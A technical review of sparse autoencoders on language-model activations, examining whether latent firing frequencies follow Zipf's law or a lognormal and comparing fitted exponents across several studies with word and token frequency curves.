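# Power-law firing frequencies in sparse autoencoders and the frequency of concepts in text

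## Sparse autoencoders, firing frequencies and power laws

A sparse autoencoder (SAE) is a neural network trained on the internal activations of a language model, which are the vectors the model computes for each token (a word or part of a word) in a text. The SAE has thousands or millions of units, called latents, and learns to reconstruct each vector using only a small number of them. A few latents fire on a large share of all tokens, and most fire very rarely. Plotting their frequencies on logarithmic axes, from most to least frequent, gives a curve much like the one for words, which follow Zipf's law. Under this law a word's frequency is roughly proportional to 1/r, where r is its rank, so the second word on the list turns up about half as often as the first and the tenth about a tenth as often. This resemblance suggests that latents may get their frequencies from the text itself.

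### More features than dimensions

Work on sparse autoencoders starts from the linear representation hypothesis, the idea that a network represents a meaningful property of its input as a direction in its activation space. These directions are called features. GPT-2 small, a 2019 OpenAI model that many of these studies use, has activation vectors of 768 numbers, so its activation space has room for at most 768 mutually perpendicular directions. Representing text seems to require far more. *Toy Models of Superposition* (Elhage et al., 2022) points out that large language models have information about people who are not very prominent, and presumably about more such people than the models have neurons.

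The superposition hypothesis is the usual explanation for how a network can store more features than it has dimensions. High-dimensional spaces contain huge numbers of almost perpendicular directions, and a network can store one feature along each if it can tolerate some interference. Shi, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Feature Superposition in Neural Networks*, analyze the smallest case, in which two features share a single number. Each feature is present with probability p, independently of the other. The first sets the number to +1 and the second sets it to −1. A decoder that reads a positive number as the first feature and a negative one as the second is wrong only when both are present and cancel out, which happens with probability p². At p = 0.01 that is one input in 10,000, whereas a network that used the number only for the first feature would miss the second on one input in 100. Sharing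 the number stops helping at p = 1/2, so superposition depends on features being rare. According to *Superposition Yields Robust Neural Scaling* (2025), large language models show strong superposition, in quantitative agreement with a toy model of this kind.

### How the autoencoder works

If features overlap like this, single neurons will respond to jumbles of unrelated things, and a researcher needs some other way to pull the features apart. Bricken, Templeton and colleagues (2023), in *Towards Monosemanticity*, used a network with one hidden layer. For an activation vector x it computes

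$$z = \mathrm{ReLU}\big(W_{enc}(x-b_{pre})+b_{enc}\big), \qquad \hat{x} = W_{dec}\,z+b_{pre}.$$

The vector z holds the values of the latents, and the ReLU function turns every negative value into zero. Each column of $W_{dec}$ is one latent's direction, so the reconstruction $\hat{x}$ is a weighted sum of the directions of the latents that fired. The number of latents, or width, is normally much larger than the length of x. Their largest run had 131,072 latents for a layer of 512 neurons.

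Training minimises

$$\|x-\hat{x}\|_2^2+\lambda\|z\|_1.$$

The first term is the reconstruction error. The second is the sum of all the latents' values multiplied by λ, and it pushes most of them to zero. A higher λ gives fewer active latents and a worse reconstruction. The penalty also shrinks the latents that ought to be large. *Scaling and evaluating sparse autoencoders* (Gao, Dupré la Tour and colleagues, 2024) replaces it with TopK, which keeps the k largest latents on each token, sets the rest to zero, and trains on reconstruction error alone. The researcher then chooses the sparsity directly by setting k. The OpenAI team used TopK to train an autoencoder with 16 million latents on activations from GPT-4.

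Neither loss has a term for words or concepts, and the autoencoder's only input is activation vectors. Any trace of word statistics in its latents must therefore come through those vectors.

### Counting how often latents fire

Run the autoencoder over a sample of T tokens and count, for each latent, the tokens on which its value is above zero. Divide by T and the result is the latent's firing frequency:

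$$p_i = \frac{1}{T}\,\#\{t : z_i(t) > 0\}.$$

Bricken and colleagues use the name "feature density" for the same quantity.

Firing frequencies obey one exact rule. Picture a grid with a row for every token and a column for every latent, and a tick wherever a latent fires. Ayonrinde (2024), in *Adaptive Sparse Allocation with Mutual Choice & Feature Choice Sparse Autoencoders*, treats training as the problem of placing a limited number of such ticks. Adding the ticks by column and dividing by T gives the sum of all firing frequencies. Adding them by row and dividing by T gives the mean number of latents active per token, which has the name L0. It is the same set of ticks, so

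$$\sum_i p_i = L_0.$$

In a TopK autoencoder the sum is k, whatever the width.

The firing frequencies of an autoencoder's latents add up to the average number of latents that fire per token. If that number stays about the same, latents in a wider autoencoder must fire less often on average. In *Scaling Monosemanticity*, Templeton, Conerly and colleagues (2024) trained three autoencoders on Anthropic's production model Claude 3 Sonnet, and in all three fewer than 300 latents fired on an average token. The smallest had about a million latents, nearly all in use, so the average latent fired on fewer than 1 token in 3,400. The largest had about 34 million, of which some 12 million were in use, and these fired on average on fewer than 1 token in 39,000. These averages follow from arithmetic, without any assumptions about language. They don't determine how often each latent fires. All the latents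 could fire equally often, and Ayonrinde describes an autoencoder that forces them to.

The remaining 22 million latents in the largest autoencoder were dead, meaning that they did not fire in a sample of 10 million tokens. Dead latents made up roughly 2% of the smallest autoencoder, 35% of the middle one and 65% of the largest. Gao and colleagues, who use the same cut-off, found that up to 90% of latents were dead without countermeasures, and 7% were dead in their largest autoencoder with them. Whether a latent counts as dead depends on the sample. A latent with a true firing rate of 1 in 10 million tokens has a 37% chance of not firing in such a sample, which makes the low end of any measured curve unreliable.

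The cut-off at zero also affects the measured frequency, because a faint activation counts as much as a strong one. Gao and colleagues found that TopK removes many of the faint ones, so what looks like the same latent can have different frequencies in autoencoders of different designs.

### Two pictures of the same numbers

Researchers plot firing frequencies in two ways. One is a histogram of log frequency, which shows how many latents fall into each equal step on a logarithmic scale. The other is the rank-frequency curve, with frequency against rank on logarithmic axes. Suppose the rank-frequency curve follows a power law, so that the latent of rank r has frequency

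$$f(r) = C\,r^{-s},$$

where s is the rank exponent. The rank of a latent is just the number of latents that fire at least as often as it does. Solving for r gives the number of latents at or above frequency f:

$$R(f) = (C/f)^{1/s} \propto f^{-1/s}.$$

The number of latents with firing frequencies between f and 10f is R(f) − R(10f) = $(1-10^{-1/s})\,(C/f)^{1/s}$. This is also proportional to $f^{-1/s}$, so the histogram follows the same power of f. With s = 1, each tenfold frequency range contains ten times as many latents as the range above it. For example, if 90 latents fire on between 1% and 10% of tokens, about 900 fire on between 0.1% and 1%.

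Statisticians often work with a third quantity, the density of items per unit of frequency, which falls as $f^{-\alpha}$ with α = 1 + 1/s. *Dynamics on expanding spaces* (2017) derives the relation in the other direction, s = 1/(α − 1).

| Rank exponent s | Growth in latents per tenfold drop in frequency | Density exponent α |
|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | ×100 | 3 |
| 0.8 | ×18 | 2.25 |
| 1 | ×10 | 2 |
| 1.25 | ×6.3 | 1.8 |
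| 2 | ×3.2 | 1.5 |

Newman's *Power laws, Pareto distributions and Zipf's law* uses α for the density exponent, while *Statistical Laws in Complex Systems* (2024) uses it for the rank exponent, so the same Zipf curve has α = 2 in the first and α = 1 in the second.

Real histograms have humps, whereas under any power law the histogram would keep rising to the left until the latents ran out. In one run, Bricken and colleagues found a hump around a frequency of 10⁻⁵ and another around 10⁻⁷. Just to the left of a hump's peak, each bin holds fewer latents than the one before, so the rank-frequency curve bends downward there. *Empirical Evaluation of Progressive Coding for Sparse Autoencoders* (2025) describes the same pattern in terms of rank, with an approximate power law in the middle ranks and a sharp drop in the tail.

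The hump at 10⁻⁷ probably doesn't reflect a property of language. Bricken and colleagues could interpret almost none of the latents in it, and they attributed the hump to the training process. Neel Nanda, an outside researcher who replicated their work on another one-layer model, found more than half of his latents in a similar cluster, nearly all of them with the same encoder direction. In later research notes, Anthropic's interpretability team wrote that most latents in very wide autoencoders fall in this low-frequency cluster.

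A rank-frequency plot makes such a cluster easy to overlook because the logarithmic rank axis compresses the rarest latents. With 32,768 latents, the axis spans about 4.5 powers of ten, and the rarest half of the latents takes up only the last 0.3, or about 7% of the axis. A reader therefore judges the fit mostly by the more frequent half.

Estimating an exponent by fitting a straight line is also risky. Newman generated a million random numbers from a power law with α = 2.5 and fitted a line to their histogram on logarithmic axes. The fit gave α = 2.26, with a stated error of only 0.02. The corresponding rank exponent s is 0.79, but the true value is 0.67. His preferred formula recovered α = 2.500. In terms of s, the formula is the average of ln(x/x_min) over all values x in the power-law range, where x_min is the smallest of them.

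### Zipf's law for words

In its plain form Zipf's law is the case s = 1. The Brown Corpus, a collection of about a million words of American English, contains "the" 69,971 times, "of" 36,411 times and "and" 28,852 times. Starting from "the", the law predicts about 35,000 for the second word and 23,300 for the third, so it does well on "of" and falls short on "and". The Zipf–Mandelbrot form adds an offset b,

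$$f(r) \propto \frac{1}{(r+b)^s},$$

which flattens the top ranks and leaves the rest almost unchanged. With s = 1 and b = 0.4 the prediction for "and" comes out right, at the price of overshooting "of" by about 12%.

For latents, the offset does more than improve the fit. Firing frequencies sum to L0, rather than to 1 as word frequencies do, so a plain Zipf law can require impossible frequencies at the top ranks. With 32,768 latents and an L0 of 32, the sum of 1/r over the ranks is about 11, and the top latent would have to fire on 290% of tokens. Some flattening at the top is therefore unavoidable. With an offset of 6.8, the value Ayonrinde fitted to activations of GPT-2's size, the top latent would fire on 49% of tokens, which is possible.

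Word frequencies follow Zipf's law only roughly, and the fit depends on the sample size. In *Statistical Laws in Complex Systems*, the curve 1/r agrees remarkably well with single books, with no fitted parameters. Frequencies fall off faster in larger corpora, and in collections of millions of books the curve follows 1/r for a core vocabulary and then visibly steepens. The 1/r curve can't hold for every word in a large enough corpus, because "the" stays at about 7% of the text however much is added, and at that share the first million or so distinct words would account for the whole text. So a steeper tail does not by itself make the curve for latents different from the curve for words.

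A match in shape is also weak evidence about causes. Typing at random, with the space bar included, produces "words" whose frequencies follow a power law. A log-normal distribution, which is a bell curve on a logarithmic scale, can look like a power law over a wide range if it is broad enough. Both points come from the literature on word counts, where researchers still disagree about why Zipf's law holds after a century of work.

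### Latents, features and concepts

Much of the confusion in this area comes from three frequencies that often share a name. The frequency of a latent is how often one unit of an autoencoder fires. The frequency of a feature is how often the language model itself uses a given direction. Nobody can measure this in a trained model, because nobody has a list of its features. Researchers know it only for data they built themselves, such as *SynthSAEBench* (2026), a benchmark of artificial activations whose features fire with Zipf-like probabilities by default. The frequency of a concept is how often something a person can name, such as a city or a chemical element, occurs in text.

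Terminology makes this worse. Bricken and colleagues and Templeton and colleagues call their latents "features". Peng, Movva and colleagues (2026) do the same in *Position*, but they reserve "concept" for a characteristic that one can describe in words.

A latent's firing frequency can differ from the frequency of the concept it represents, as an Arabic-script latent from Bricken and colleagues shows. Arabic script accounts for 0.13% of the tokens in their training text. Of the tokens on which the latent fires, 81% are in Arabic script, a share that rises from 25% where the latent barely fires to 98% where it fires strongly. The latent also fails to fire on several instances of the Arabic prefix "al-", where a different Arabic latent fires instead. Several latents, each with its own firing frequency, can therefore cover one concept. Firing frequencies also depend on the autoencoder's width.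 In a larger autoencoder, several narrow latents may replace one broad one (feature splitting), and a general latent may stop firing where a more specific one has taken over its role (feature absorption).

A latent also may not correspond to a feature of the network. When Bricken and colleagues trained an autoencoder on a transformer with randomised weights, it still produced many latents that each responded to a single token. These latents can only reflect the text. Shi and colleagues also point out that a latent can be described well in words even if the network doesn't use it for anything.

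This bears on whether the rank-frequency curve of latents tracks the frequency of things in text or takes its shape from the autoencoder and its training. It also bears on whether a concept has to reach some minimum frequency before it gets its own latent. Bricken and colleagues suspected that rare features are harder for an autoencoder to find because they appear less often in its training data. Templeton and colleagues reported, as one of their main results, that a concept's frequency appears to be systematically related to the autoencoder width needed to resolve it.

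## Rank-frequency curves measured on trained autoencoders

Three studies have fitted a power law to the firing frequencies of trained autoencoders and published the exponent s, which ranges from 0.57 to 1.20 across them.

Ayonrinde published the earliest of these fits in 2024. He took autoencoders that Gao and colleagues had released, sorted the latents by frequency and fitted a Zipf–Mandelbrot curve. Peter and Søgaard, in *Empirical Evaluation of Progressive Coding for Sparse Autoencoders*, trained three TopK autoencoders on Gemma-2-2b, a small open language model from Google, and fitted a straight line to each curve on logarithmic axes. Michaud, Gorton and McGrath (2025), in *Understanding sparse autoencoder scaling in the presence of feature manifolds*, measured slopes on Gemma Scope, a public collection of JumpReLU autoencoders for the Gemma 2 models. In a JumpReLU autoencoder, each latent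 fires only when its value exceeds its own threshold.

| Study | Model and layer | Number of latents | Tokens counted | Ranks fitted | s | R² |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ayonrinde | GPT-2-sized activations, layer not stated | not stated, above 20,000 | not stated | all | about 1.0, offset about 6.8 | 0.982 |
| Ayonrinde | same | same | same | 100–20,000 | same curve | 0.996 |
| Peter and Søgaard | Gemma-2-2b, layer 2 | 16,384; 32,768; 65,536 | 100,000 | all | 1.00 to 1.20 | 0.868 to 0.887 |
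| Michaud and colleagues | Gemma 2, layer not stated | about 16,000 | not stated | 100–10,000 | 0.74 | not stated |
| Michaud and colleagues | Gemma 2, layer not stated | about 32,000 | not stated | 100–10,000 | 0.57 | not stated |

These differences in s have a large effect on relative firing frequencies. At s = 0.57, the latent at rank 100 fires 14 times as often as the one at rank 10,000, and at s = 0.74 it fires 30 times as often. The ratio is 94 for Ayonrinde's curve and 250 at s = 1.20.

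Michaud and colleagues write a feature's frequency as proportional to rank to the power −(1 + α), so their α is s − 1. They read their slopes of −0.57 to −0.74 as implying an α of roughly 0.5 to 0.7, but by their own definition a slope of −0.74 gives α = −0.26, and an α of 0.7 would need a slope of −1.7. The table uses the slopes as measured. Michaud and colleagues also warn that latents may not match the model's features one to one, in which case the slope for latents would differ from the slope for features.

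Later work has already built on the idea that these curves are Zipfian. *SynthSAEBench* justifies its Zipf-like default by stating that "concept frequencies in natural data follow power laws" and cites Ayonrinde, among others, although he measured the frequencies of latents, not concepts. The title of *Latent Terms* (2026) applies the word "Zipfian" to the vocabularies that can be extracted from dense retrievers (models that turn text into vectors for search).

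### The flat top

A plain Zipf curve, in which firing frequency is proportional to 1/r at rank r, would require the top latents to fire on more than 100% of tokens, so the measured curve has to flatten at the top ranks. With 16,384 latents and an L0 of 50, the sum of 1/r over all ranks is about 10.3, so the top latent would have to fire on about 490% of tokens and the next three on more than 100% each.

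With an offset b and s = 1, the frequency at rank r is

$$f(r)=\frac{L_0}{S\,(r+b)},\qquad S=\sum_{i=1}^{N}\frac{1}{i+b}\approx\ln\frac{N+b+\tfrac12}{b+\tfrac12}.$$

At Ayonrinde's offset of 6.8, S drops to 7.7. The most frequent latent fires on 83% of tokens and the least frequent on about 0.04%.

But the offset has to grow with L0. For s = 1, the top latent fires on at most 100% of tokens only if 1 + b is at least L0/S. Peter and Søgaard gave their three autoencoders 64, 128 and 256 active latents per token, increasing the number with the width, so the offsets had to be at least 7, 16 and 33. Their curves therefore had to flatten at the top, where a straight line with no offset could not fit. Ayonrinde found that he could reuse similar values of the exponent and the offset across widths, and his procedure also caps the number of tokens that any latent may take.

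How much the curve must flatten at the top ranks also depends on s. If the slope of 0.57 held over all 32,768 ranks with an L0 of 50, the top latent would fire on 25% of tokens, so no offset is needed. At s = 0.74 with 16,384 latents and the same L0, it would fire on 112% of tokens, and a slight bend is enough to bring that below 100%.

Gao and colleagues manually examined the most frequent latents in a range of autoencoders for layer 8 of GPT-2 small and found that the same ones recurred. The two most frequent always track position. One fires on about 40% of tokens, increasingly towards the end of the context, and the other on about 35%, increasingly towards the beginning. The third fires on about 30% of tokens. It responds to the first token of the context, and also has weak activations elsewhere that the team could not interpret and attributed to interference. Another recurring latent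 fires on about 20% of tokens, most strongly on repetitive text such as lists of dates or chapter numbers.

Ayonrinde's curve predicts the ratios between these frequencies quite well. The ratio of two frequencies on his curve depends only on their ranks and the offset, not on L0 or width. The curve predicts that the second latent fires 0.89 times as often as the first, and the third 0.80 times as often as the first. The observed ratios are 0.88 and 0.75. Three latents are a small sample, and it is a little odd that they fit a Zipf curve, since none of them represents a word or a topic.

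The frequencies of the two position latents depend partly on the design of the autoencoder. Gao and colleagues thought that TopK probably cuts off the weaker activations of both. With a larger k, both would presumably fire more often. At very large k the whole top of the curve changes, because GPT-2 small autoencoders begin to find solutions with many dense latents around k = 256, and especially at k = 512. An autoencoder that can use 512 latents to reconstruct a vector of 768 numbers is under little pressure to keep them sparse.

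Researchers disagree about whether latents this frequent are worth having. *Sparse Autoencoders Can Capture Language-Specific Concepts Across Diverse Languages* (2025) counts a latent as high-frequency when it fires on more than 10% of tokens. In the example with 16,384 latents and an offset of 6.8, about 58 latents would pass that threshold and together account for 14 of the 50 latents active on an average token. *Dense SAE Latents Are Features, Not Bugs* (2025) defends such latents as features. If that is right, any description of how often a language model uses its features should include the flat top of the curve, and a fit that starts at rank 100 leaves out a sizeable part of what the autoencoder does.

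### The steep drop at the rare end

At the other end of the curve, the measured frequencies fall below the fit. Ayonrinde found a considerable gap from about rank 20,000 onwards. Peter and Søgaard described a sharp drop that appears in all three of their autoencoders.

Part of a drop like this can come from the limited sample size. If tokens are independent, a latent of frequency f has a chance of about $e^{-fT}$ of never firing in T tokens, so a latent with a frequency of 1 in 100,000 has a 37% chance of never firing in Peter and Søgaard's sample. A count of zero can't be shown on a logarithmic plot, so latents that never fire are left out of the fit. Latents of the same frequency that fire at least once look too frequent, because their average count is 1.6 instead of the expected 1.

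Tokens from the same passage aren't independent. Peter and Søgaard trained on passages of 512 tokens. If their test text came in passages of the same length, 100,000 tokens is only about 195 passages. A latent for a subject that comes up in one passage out of a thousand would never fire in 82% of such samples, however often it fires within passages on that subject.

Still, counting error probably can't explain the whole drop. The average latent in each of their autoencoders fires on 0.39% of tokens, or about 390 times in the sample. A Zipf–Mandelbrot curve with s = 1 and the smallest workable offset puts the rarest latent at about 50 firings. If its firings aren't clustered, a latent expected to fire 50 times will almost never fire only twice or not at all. Latents with counts that low must either be much rarer than the curve predicts or fire in bursts that the sample missed.

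Ayonrinde attributes the drop to training. A latent that rarely fires gets few gradient updates, which leaves it less useful, so it fires even less and may eventually die. He calls such latents "dying" and defines them as those that are among the 25% least frequent and fire less than 60% as often as the fitted curve predicts for their rank. If this is right, language might contain plenty for those latents to represent, but the autoencoder failed to learn it.

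He also compared the curve before and after training. At initialisation, the frequencies follow a Zipf curve for roughly the first 3,000 ranks and then fall away. After training, the break comes at about rank 24,000. This eightfold extension fits his account, in which latents move up onto the curve during training. But an untrained autoencoder has learned no concepts and still follows the curve for the first 3,000 ranks, which makes it harder to read the shape as a sign of learned concepts.

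Gao and colleagues had introduced an extra loss term that trains dead latents to reconstruct the error left by the live ones. Ayonrinde extended it to dying latents, which he identified as those that fall too far below a Zipf curve. This reduced the number of dead latents. But since the training itself relies on a Zipf curve, the rank-frequency curves of autoencoders trained this way are not evidence for Zipf's law.

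Training length is another possible explanation. Peter and Søgaard trained on 50 million tokens, which gives a latent with a frequency of 1 in a million about 50 chances to learn. They say the Gemma Scope autoencoders were trained on at least ten times as many tokens. A longer run might raise the rare end of their curves, but they didn't test this.

### Forcing a Zipf allocation

In Ayonrinde's Feature Choice design, the researcher sets in advance how many tokens each latent may fire on in a batch, and each latent fires on the tokens that activate it most strongly. Ayonrinde compared a uniform allocation, which gives every latent the same number of tokens, with a Zipf allocation, which follows the fitted curve.

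The Zipf version scored more than 10% higher on loss recovered, the share of the language model's predictive performance that remains when the autoencoder's reconstruction replaces the original activations. Ayonrinde takes the gap as additional evidence that naturally occurring features are not uniformly distributed.

That conclusion seems right, but weak. His autoencoders had 0.8% of their latents active on average, so the uniform version makes every latent fire on 0.8% of tokens, or about 12 in each batch of 1,536. A latent for commas then misses most commas, and a latent for a rare chemical fires on 12 tokens per batch even when none of them mention the chemical. Almost any uneven allocation would do better. To support Zipf's law in particular, the experiment would need to compare it with other uneven allocations, such as a lognormal or a power law with s = 0.7, and Ayonrinde reports no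 such comparison.

The batch size also limits how rare a latent the test can cover. The smallest allocation above zero is one token per batch, which at 1,536 tokens is a frequency of about 1 in 1,500. A batch of that size therefore can't match the frequency of latents that should fire once in 100,000 tokens.

He speculates that the cause may be preferential attachment, an idea from the literature on word frequencies that things already in frequent use tend to be used even more. A latent that happens to respond strongly early in training would get more gradient, improve, and become useful on more tokens. He calls for work on an explicit mechanism.

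### Is it a power law?

A high R² on logarithmic axes is weak evidence for a power law, because sorting accounts for much of the fit. The researcher assigns the ranks by sorting the frequencies from highest to lowest, so the curve can never rise, and the points can't scatter around it the way independent measurements would. Frequencies that don't follow a power law can therefore also fit a straight line well.

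It is possible to work out how respectable. Suppose the frequencies of a very large number of latents come from some known distribution, and someone fits a straight line through all the ranks on logarithmic axes. The results follow from the distribution alone:

| Distribution of the frequencies | Fitted s | R² |
|---|---|---|
| Uniform between zero and a maximum | 0.64 | 0.42 |
| Exponential | 1.00 | 0.61 |
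| Lognormal with σ = 1.2 | 1.08 | 0.82 |
| Exact Zipf law | 1.00 | 1.00 |

Here σ is the standard deviation of the natural logarithm of the frequency. An exponential distribution has no heavy tail, but its fitted exponent is still exactly 1. The lognormal R² is 0.82 for every σ, and it rises to 0.87 if the plot omits the rarest 5% of latents and to 0.89 if it omits the rarest 10%. Peter and Søgaard's values of 0.868 to 0.887 are close to these, so their fits can't distinguish a power law from a lognormal.

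Ayonrinde's fit is the best evidence for a power law in any of the three studies. For 32,768 latents with lognormal frequencies, a straight line through ranks 100 to 20,000 reaches an R² of about 0.96. He reports 0.996, which leaves a tenth as much variation unexplained. If he computed R² on logarithms (he doesn't state this) and the assumed width is about right, the middle of his curve is straighter than a lognormal would be.

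Ayonrinde described the autoencoders from Gao and colleagues' paper with a Zipf curve, but Gao and colleagues described them differently. Over a sample of 15 million tokens, they found that the logarithm of a latent's firing frequency is "approximately Gaussian", which makes the frequency approximately lognormal. They also saw a single hump in the histogram, which a power law does not have. The hump moves to lower frequencies as the number of latents rises with k held fixed.

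They found a different shape for importance, the average squared activation of a latent, which roughly gives its effect on the reconstruction error. The logarithm of importance looked more like a Laplace distribution, which has a sharp peak and straight sides on a logarithmic scale. If the logarithm of a quantity follows a Laplace distribution, the quantity itself follows an exact power law above the peak. So a heavy-tailed law might fit importance better than it fits frequency. Peter and Søgaard's fits don't support this, since their R² is lower for squared activation (0.741 to 0.857) than for frequency. But they fitted all ranks, and the power law would no longer apply below the peak.

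The alternatives predict different curves. A power law with a cutoff, or one truncated at a frequency of 1, follows a straight line through the middle and the rare end and flattens at the top. That handles the most frequent latents, but the steep drop at the other end needs a separate explanation. A lognormal bends everywhere. With Φ for the cumulative normal distribution and μ for the mean log frequency, the number of latents at or above frequency f is

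$$R(f)=N\left[1-\Phi\!\left(\frac{\ln f-\mu}{\sigma}\right)\right],$$

and the local value of s climbs steadily with rank. For 32,768 latents and σ = 1.2 it is 0.4 at rank 100, 0.5 at rank 1,000, 1.0 at rank 10,000 and 1.9 at rank 20,000. After that the curve plunges. A single formula with no special provisions gives a flat top, a middle that looks fairly straight, and a steep rare end.

A lognormal distribution of firing frequencies could also account for Ayonrinde's dying latents. With 32,768 latents and 32 active per token, a lognormal with σ = 1.8 stays within a factor of 1.7 of his fitted curve from rank 100 to rank 20,000, then falls to an eighth of it by rank 30,000. Every latent in the least frequent quarter would meet his definition of dying, even though the example includes no training failure. The plot alone therefore doesn't show whether the drop he found is a training failure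 or the ordinary lower half of a lognormal.

A lognormal can also look like Zipf's law in other settings. *Scaling limit of the Random Language Model* (2026) derives a lognormal spectrum for word frequencies in a mathematical model of grammar. Its local exponent drifts by only about 0.1 over several powers of ten in frequency, so the curve from an ordinary corpus would be very close to a straight line. For latents with σ near 1.2 the drift is much larger, which should make a lognormal easier to distinguish from Zipf's law.

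The standard way to separate them comes from Clauset, Shalizi and Newman, in *Power-law distributions in empirical data* (2007), which *Statistical Laws in Complex Systems* calls extremely influential. *Ratio of Quantiles Indicates Burstiness with Fewer False Negatives* (2026) sets out the procedure as it is now used:

1. Fit a power law to the data above some minimum value, which the fit also estimates.
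2. Simulate data from the fitted law and check whether the real data lie further from it than the simulated data usually do. A p-value below 0.1 counts against the power law.
3. Compare the power law with other distributions above the same minimum, by asking which gives the observed data the higher likelihood.

The third step matters because a power law can pass the second and still fit worse than another distribution. *Deterministic scale-invariant dynamics in a logistic Game-of-Life model* (2024) reports an example in its own data, where a power law with an exponential cutoff fit better than the pure power law at one of two critical points.

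Whether a power law fits significantly better than an exponential can depend on the minimum value included in the fit. *Ratio of Quantiles*, which studies gaps between events, found no significant advantage for the power law on its "rest" dataset when the minimum was estimated as part of the fit (p = 0.1). With the minimum fixed at 0.3, the power law fit better, with a p-value around 10⁻²⁰⁸. The three studies of latents chose their ranges by hand or used every rank, so their results may be similarly sensitive.

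None of the three ran this test, though the data for it are public. Ayonrinde compared his Zipf curve only with a uniform allocation, Peter and Søgaard reported R² for a straight line, and Michaud and colleagues reported slopes with the caveat "assuming it's even a power law". The test would need adapting, because frequencies cannot exceed 1 and must add up to L0. With tens of thousands of latents, the second step would probably reject an exact power law over tiny deviations, so the comparison with a lognormal is the informative part.

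### Why the exponents disagree

The studies differ in language model, layer, autoencoder design, L0, training length, sample size and fitting method, any of which could change s. The range of ranks alone may be enough to explain the differences in s.

If the frequencies in the Gemma autoencoders were lognormal with σ = 1.2 throughout, the average slope between ranks 100 and 10,000 would be 0.73 with 16,384 latents and 0.58 with 32,768. Michaud and colleagues measured 0.74 and 0.57. A line fitted through all the ranks would have a slope of 1.08, and Peter and Søgaard got 1.00 to 1.20. One parameter comes close to reproducing the whole spread in the Gemma results. Fits that stop at rank 10,000 cover mostly the shallow part of the curve, while fits that run to the last latent also include the steep end.

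This is an after-the-fact calculation on five numbers from autoencoders with different designs. A Zipf–Mandelbrot curve with s = 1 could also give the Gemma Scope slopes, but only with offsets of about 240 and 670, far above Ayonrinde's 6.8. The lognormal account also does not easily explain Ayonrinde's R² of 0.996 or Peter and Søgaard's fits, which are somewhat straighter than a full lognormal allows.

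Width seems to affect the slope in both Gemma studies. The wider Gemma Scope autoencoder had a shallower slope between ranks 100 and 10,000, and Peter and Søgaard's wider autoencoders had slightly flatter curves. Peter and Søgaard suggest that importance becomes diluted as one latent splits into several in a larger autoencoder. If firing frequencies are lognormal, the Gemma Scope difference would arise even without a change in the distribution's shape, because those ranks cover a smaller share of a wider autoencoder's latents, and the latents in that share fire more frequently.

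The exponent could also depend on the layer. Peter and Søgaard used layer 2, close to the model's input, where activations may still mostly encode the current token. Ayonrinde trained his own autoencoders on layer 6 of GPT-2 small, but he doesn't say which layer the fitted curve comes from. Nobody has published the exponent for each layer of one model with everything else held fixed.

Google's newer collection, Gemma Scope 2, would make that comparison possible. It covers the full Gemma 3 family, from 270 million to 27 billion parameters, according to *A Mechanistic Investigation of Supervised Fine Tuning* (2026). Even the original collection would distinguish a power law from a lognormal, since it includes autoencoders with about 262,000 latents. At that width, the slope between ranks 100 and 10,000 should stay about the same if the curve is a power law in its middle ranks, but fall to about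 0.42 if the frequencies are lognormal with σ still at 1.2.

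## Comparing latent frequencies with word and concept frequencies

If latents get their frequencies from the text, their frequency curve should resemble the curve for the things the text contains. Tokens are the easiest of these to count. Cao, Valiant and Liang (2025), in *On the Entropy Calibration of Language Models*, fitted a power law to the 5,000 most common tokens in three datasets. Enoch and Dohmatob (2026), in *Exact Scaling Laws for a Random-Features Bigram Model*, give exponents for two more datasets. Both papers use α for the rank exponent, so their figures need no conversion.

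| Text | Contents | s | Source |
|---|---|---|---|
| WikiText | Wikipedia articles | 0.92 | Cao and colleagues |
| WritingPrompts | short stories from Reddit | 1.11 | Cao and colleagues |
| CodeContests | solutions to programming problems | 1.5 | Cao and colleagues |
| WikiText-2 | Wikipedia articles | 0.94 | Enoch and Dohmatob |
| OpenWebText | web pages | 0.94 | Enoch and Dohmatob |

Whole words behave similarly. *Scaling limit of the Random Language Model* cites measurements in many languages that put the density exponent at about 2 for words more common than 1 in 10,000 and about 1.7 for much rarer ones. This means the curve steepens from s = 1 to about s = 1.4 as words get rarer.

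The exponents for prose, 0.92 to 1.11, fall inside the range of 0.57 to 1.20 for latents, but the match is weak. With s = 0.94, the token at rank 100 appears about 77 times as often as the token at rank 10,000. Over the same ranks, the two Gemma Scope curves fall only 30-fold and 14-fold. The Gemma exponents that agree with prose come from straight lines fitted to all the ranks, and such a fit has a slope of 1 even when the frequencies are exponential.

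No comparable table exists for concepts because there is no agreed list of concepts to count. Cao and colleagues posit that concepts are about as heavy-tailed as tokens, but they measure only tokens.

Tokens also can't account for most of the firing, because token frequencies add up to 1 while latent frequencies add up to L0. Suppose an autoencoder had a latent for every token, which fired whenever that token appeared and nowhere else. Together these latents would fire once per position. With an L0 of 50, the other 49 firings per position would have to come from latents for something else, such as position, grammar or topic.

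### Treating latents as words

*Latent Terms* makes the most direct comparison with words. The team trained TopK autoencoders with 32,768 latents, 16 of them active per token, on the outputs of three retrieval models. They then treated each latent as a word and searched with BM25, a standard formula that scores a document by the query words it contains. BM25 gives more weight to words with a low document frequency, meaning that few documents contain them. The team plotted the document frequencies of one model's latents on MS MARCO, a large collection of passages for testing search engines, beside the same curve for ordinary words.

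The paper calls a group of very frequent latents saturated. After that group, the curve is less steep than the one for words. The paper describes the result as not a perfect fit but "Zipfian in nature". It reports no exponent, R² or comparison with a lognormal, so the claim is based on how the plot looks.

Part of the difference between latents and words probably comes from counting documents instead of tokens. If firings are independent, a latent that fires on 5% of tokens will appear in 95% of 60-token passages, and one that fires on 0.05% will appear in 3%, so a hundredfold difference in firing frequency becomes a thirtyfold difference in document frequency. The same thing happens to words, but less, because a 60-token passage contains at most 60 different words but up to 960 different latents.

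The search results give some indirect support. Averaged over five datasets, the latents had an nDCG@10 of 0.582 with BM25 and 0.381 with a plain dot product, which ignores how common each latent is. (nDCG@10 measures how well the top ten results are ordered, with 1 as the maximum.) SPLADE, a retriever trained to produce sparse word weights, showed the opposite pattern, scoring 0.455 with BM25 and 0.568 with the dot product. Its frequency curve also lacks the very frequent terms that resemble "the" and "of". So BM25 works well on latents because their frequencies carry information about which ones matter. But BM25 doesn't need an exponent of 1, since a lognormal spread of frequencies would also give it common terms to discount and rare ones to reward.

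At least some of the most frequent latents are useful too. Deleting the 327 most frequent latents, 1% of the total, lowered the score on MS MARCO by 1%, and deleting the top 10% lowered it by 8%.

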